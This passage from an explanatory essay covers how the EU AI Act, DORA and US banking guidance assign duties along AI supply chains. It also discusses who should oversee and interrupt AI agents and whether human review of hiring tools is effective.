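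An employer can also become a legal provider without building anything new. If it sets up a general chat assistant to rank job applicants, it may have changed the assistant's intended purpose to a high-risk one. The assistant's original provider must then give the employer documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing. The original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

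Suppliers have another reason to include such a clause. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the draft guidelines treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, so a supplier can avoid the classification and the duty to help with one well-drafted restriction. An employer that ignores the restriction has all the legal duties of a provider but no right to the supplier's help under that rule.

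Self-hosting an open-weight model gives the employer all the logs and a fixed version, but the employer may be entitled to less information about the model. Makers of models released under a free and open-source licence don't have to provide the documentation for companies that build on them, unless the model counts as posing systemic risks. An employer that fine-tunes the model doesn't automatically take on the duties of the model's maker, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

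Real supply chains may have more links than this one. For example, the employer might buy the model through a cloud platform and the hiring software from a consultant. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes that such chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles the Act defines. Supervision is also split between a national authority, which would supervise this employer's tool, and the Commission, which supervises the model underneath it. If the tool treats applicants unfairly because of a fault in the model, the two would have to work together.

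### Rules for workers and banks

The Act lets EU countries keep or introduce rules more favourable to employees whose employers use AI (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

California adopted a law in September 2026 against firing decisions made by AI alone. Such a rule puts a person in the loop, in Baum and Laux's sense, because the system can't complete a dismissal by itself. But the rule can't ensure that the manager does more than sign a decision the system has prepared.

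Banks had rules on outside suppliers long before they used language models, and the AI Act relies on some of these rules. A bank that uses a high-risk system, for example to assess whether people can repay a loan, meets the Act's basic monitoring duty by following existing financial rules on internal governance. It keeps the system's logs with the records those rules require.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, covers technology services that banks buy from outside providers. A bank remains fully responsible for its legal obligations when it uses such a service. If the service supports a critical or important function, the bank needs audit rights and an exit plan. The law doesn't single out generative AI, but its definition of technology services is broad enough to include a model accessed through an API.

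In the United States, the federal banking regulators took the same view of responsibility in their 2023 guidance on suppliers, which covers business arrangements of every kind. They also have guidance on model risk, meaning the losses a bank can suffer from a faulty or misused model. They replaced the 2011 version in April 2026, and the new version excludes generative AI and AI agents. A US bank that uses an external language model in its loan process therefore has guidance on managing the supplier, but the model-risk guidance doesn't cover how to validate the model.

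### Who should oversee an agent?

The AI Act doesn't set separate oversight duties for agents. The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific division of work. It isn't law, but it draws on the practices of AI developers and government frameworks from several countries.

| | Agent developer | Deployer | Whoever controls the shared part |
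|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Builds review screens and ways for the agent to pause and ask | Chooses when people approve, monitor or review in batches | Keeps oversight coherent when agents hand work to each other or cross company boundaries |
| Interruption | Builds controls outside the agent's own reasoning, from slowing it down to shutting it off | Decides how serious a problem must be before someone intervenes | Reverses the agent's effects where necessary |

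The last column matches who has control more closely than the AI Act does. Under the Act, an employer that puts its name on a hiring agent is the legal provider even if another company runs every part of it. Under the Singapore principles, the company that controls the environment where the agent works is responsible for undoing its actions. If the agent wrongly closes 300 applications in the service provider's database, the service provider would have to reopen them, and the employer would still have to write to the applicants.

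Bengio and colleagues also suggest relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This saves effort, but the evidence of reliability must come from something other than past approvals, because recruiters may accept an agent's proposals without reading them.

### Does the law demand something that doesn't work?

Critics say such rules require human oversight without showing that it protects anyone. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, argues that there is no evidence oversight works. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes an expert who warns that too many people see oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is checking it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that users bear almost all of the burden of oversight but rarely get the tools they need, and that few people ask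 whether effective oversight of a given system is possible.

The human reviewers in the experiments described earlier caught some errors, so "no evidence" is an overstatement. But they missed far too many for a law to assume that a trained person with a stop button will prevent most harm.

The law still assigns responsibility, which matters even when reviewers are fallible. If the hiring tool rejects qualified people, the employer can't simply blame the model or the recruiter, because the Act places the duties on companies. The employer had to choose a competent overseer, monitor the tool and suspend it if there was reason to suspect a risk. Article 14 also treats oversight as only one of the Act's requirements, meant particularly for risks that remain after a company has met the others.

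This is a good answer to the claim that the rules are pointless, but it barely helps the 36 applicants. A company could appoint a qualified recruiter, write a training manual and install a stop button, and still miss nearly every wrongful rejection. Responsibility improves oversight only if someone can show that the oversight was inadequate, which is hard when nobody has measured it.

Much therefore depends on how regulators interpret the word "effectively" in Article 14. The critics are largely right if regulators accept a list of features and job titles as evidence of effective oversight. If regulators ask for results instead, an employer could add 20 invented CVs that show strong candidates to the rejected pile and report how many its recruiters recover. The Act doesn't explicitly require such a test, but forthcoming guidance and standards could recommend one.
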